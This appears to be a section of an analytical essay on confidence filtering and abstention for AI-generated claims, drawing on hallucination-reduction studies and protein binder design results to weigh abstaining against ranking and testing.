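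How a test is scored determines whether blocking answers looks worthwhile. When only accuracy counted, the consistency filter lowered all four models' scores, which gives developers a reason not to use it. With an open rubric, the filter raised their scores at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

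For discovery, though, even a small penalty for wrong claims is enough to make withholding everything the best choice. In the worked case, each kept claim has an 11% chance of being right, so any penalty above 0.12 makes it best to withhold all 110, including the 12 discoveries.

The person asking can meet this objection by choosing the penalty. For someone who will test every claim, a wrong claim costs only the price of a test, so the right threshold is *C*/*V*. With a $100 test and a $100,000 discovery, that is 0.1%, and the prompt could ask for any conjecture with at least that chance of being true. It is unclear whether models can follow such an instruction. Kalai and colleagues tested thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, but most of the thresholds that matter for discovery lie between 0% and 50%. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that scoring answers only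 as right, wrong or withheld leaves out replies such as "I would guess".

### Reducing hallucinations and creativity

Some methods try to make a model's answers more accurate in the first place. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested whether three of them also make a model less inventive:

- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them and revises the draft.
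- DoLa takes the token scores from a late layer of the model and subtracts those from an earlier layer.
- Retrieval-augmented generation adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The researchers tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the models wrote programs for puzzles with a growing list of restrictions, and the score was the share of techniques in a program that did not appear in about 30 human solutions. In the second, the models wrote stories, and the score was the variety of word sequences.

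| Method | Change in score, programming | Change in score, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Mostly up, by as much as 12.5% | Up 2% to 8% |
| DoLa | Mostly down, by up to 2.5% | Down 2% to 8% |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues had expected all three to suppress creativity. They think that checking questions lead a model to consider more alternatives, and that DoLa subtracts the layers that help most with unusual output. They found that early layers best predicted unusual programs, which supports the second idea. The methods had little effect on how often programs were correct within the restrictions.

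These results suggest that a method can reduce hallucinations without reducing variety. They are weak evidence about discovery, because the programming score counts an unusual technique even if the program fails its tests, and a story can use varied wording without containing a new idea. None of the three methods discards finished answers based on uncertainty, so the study can't show how many discoveries such a filter would lose.

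### Protein design, where confidence filters work

The best evidence for filtering on confidence comes from laboratories that design proteins to bind to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. Design software proposes new proteins, most of which fail. Before making any, researchers filter them with a model such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the joint structure of the protein and its target and estimates the error in that prediction. Because a different program proposed the designs, the filter is more like a verifier than a model assessing its own answer, though it still relies on a model's confidence about proteins that nobody has made.

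In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), Bennett, Coventry and colleagues tested this filter on four new targets. For each target, they generated about two million designs, then made roughly 15,000 chosen by older physics-based filters and 5,000 chosen by AlphaFold2's confidence. Both filters found binders on two targets, where the success rate with AlphaFold2 was 8 times as high on one and 30 times as high on the other. On the remaining two targets, only AlphaFold2 found any. Overall success rates were still below 1%.

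Recent methods succeed far more often than earlier ones. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two of Anthropic's models ran whole design campaigns and ranked 30 designs per target, mainly by confidence scores from three structure predictors. Two outside laboratories then measured the binding.

| Designs counted in each ranking | Share that bound |
|---|---|
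| Top 1 | 49% |
| Top 5 | 44% |
| Top 10 | 39% |
| All 30 | 28% |

The designs were new. For 98% of them, no protein in the main public database of structures matched at 30% or more of the sequence. So filtering on a model's confidence can find successes among things nobody has made before. But the novelty was limited. On eight of the ten targets with a known natural partner, at least 91% of the designs were meant to bind the same spot as the partner.

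#### What the filters missed

Even when a filter has high precision, it is hard to know how many binders it discards, because researchers rarely make the rejected designs. A few cases are known. Bennett and colleagues found that plain AlphaFold2 predicted two proven binders of the coronavirus spike protein to be unbound, because it modelled a loop in the spike incorrectly. They fixed this by giving it the target's structure and the intended design as a starting point, but they could spot the error only because the real structures were known.

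Another case involves Cas9, an enzyme used in gene editing. Shanehsazzadeh had every tested design rescored under uniform settings and reports that the scores for this target were near zero, mostly because the predictors couldn't model the enzyme together with its guide RNA. Some of the designs still bound Cas9, but a fixed cut-off on those scores would have discarded them all.

Confidence is less useful in other parts of the field. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of protein design success by AlphaFold, ESMFold, and ProteinMPNN* found that, among 614 designed proteins, many failed designs had better confidence scores than successful ones. For antibodies, *Structural plausibility without binding specificity* found that a commonly used confidence score often failed to separate true pairings from false ones.

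*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses data that also include the binders a filter would miss. The data come from an older experiment that tested about 480,000 designs in the laboratory without any AlphaFold filter and found 1,385 binders. The top 1% of designs by confidence contained largely different binders depending on the predictor. Requiring several predictors to agree sharply reduced recall, the share of all binders that were kept.

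The worked case shows why. Suppose a second filter has the same pass rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Rule | Correct claims kept | Wrong claims kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Both filters must pass a claim | about 7 | about 10 | 42% |
| Either filter may pass a claim | about 17 | about 186 | 8% |

The middle rule suits expensive tests, and the last one suits cheap tests. Protein laboratories run both kinds. *mBER* describes a screen of more than a million antibody designs that measured over 100 million interactions, while Shanehsazzadeh had 30 designs made for each target per campaign.

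Liu and colleagues also warn that software that optimizes a design for a predictor's confidence may exploit the predictor's weaknesses, much as a long search can exploit a weak verifier. Such designs can still work. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports laboratory success rates between 10% and 100% for designs generated using the predictor AlphaFold2.

Missing a binder also matters less than missing a theorem. A drug developer may need only one good binder per target, so *V* drops steeply after the first success, whereas each of eight lost theorems is a separate loss. The top five designs in each of Shanehsazzadeh's rankings included only about a quarter of all the binders, but at least one for 13 of the 14 targets that had any.

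### Abstaining, ranking or testing

The case for strict abstention, where a model stays silent unless it is probably right, is strong when readers act on answers without checking them, as many do with medical advice. The 110 kept claims would give such readers about eight false claims for every true one. The main objection is that people can't test claims they never see. Strict abstention therefore suits an assistant for the public better than a tool for researchers who can run tests.

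Ranking keeps every claim and puts the most promising first. A laboratory can start at the top and stop when the next claim is no longer worth the price of a test. If it has money for only 110 tests, the remaining claims go untested, as they would under a filter, but they stay on the list and the laboratory can return to them if tests become cheaper. Ranking within each subject also avoids the Cas9 problem, because a low score for the whole subject doesn't push its best claims below a fixed line. Ranking can't fix a score that is uninformative within the subject. On one of the 13 targets where Shanehsazzadeh could evaluate the score, it ranked designs worse than chance.

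A third position is that uncertainty is a reason to test. In active learning, software chooses the next experiments partly for what the model would learn from the results. One common rule picks the case whose outcome is hardest to predict, the one with the highest entropy (measured here in bits).

A claim with a 50% chance of being right scores the maximum of 1 bit. In the worked case, a kept claim at 11% scores 0.50 bits and a discarded claim at 0.9% scores 0.07. So this rule would also rank the kept claims first for testing. It favours claims to which the model gives a probability near 50% over those to which it gives a very low one.

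Filtering on uncertainty can keep claims that are dull or that a test can't settle, because a model may be evenly split on those too. One compromise is to score each claim by its expected value plus a bonus for uncertainty. AlphaGo's search did something similar by favouring moves it had seldom tried.

The calculation in bits also assumes that the filter's probabilities are right. A laboratory can check them by testing a random sample of the discarded claims. If it tests 89 of the 890, it has a 57% chance of finding at least one of the eight lost discoveries. The sample costs $8,900 at $100 a test, but at $5,000 a test it costs $445,000, more than two-thirds of what the laboratory would gain from testing the kept claims.
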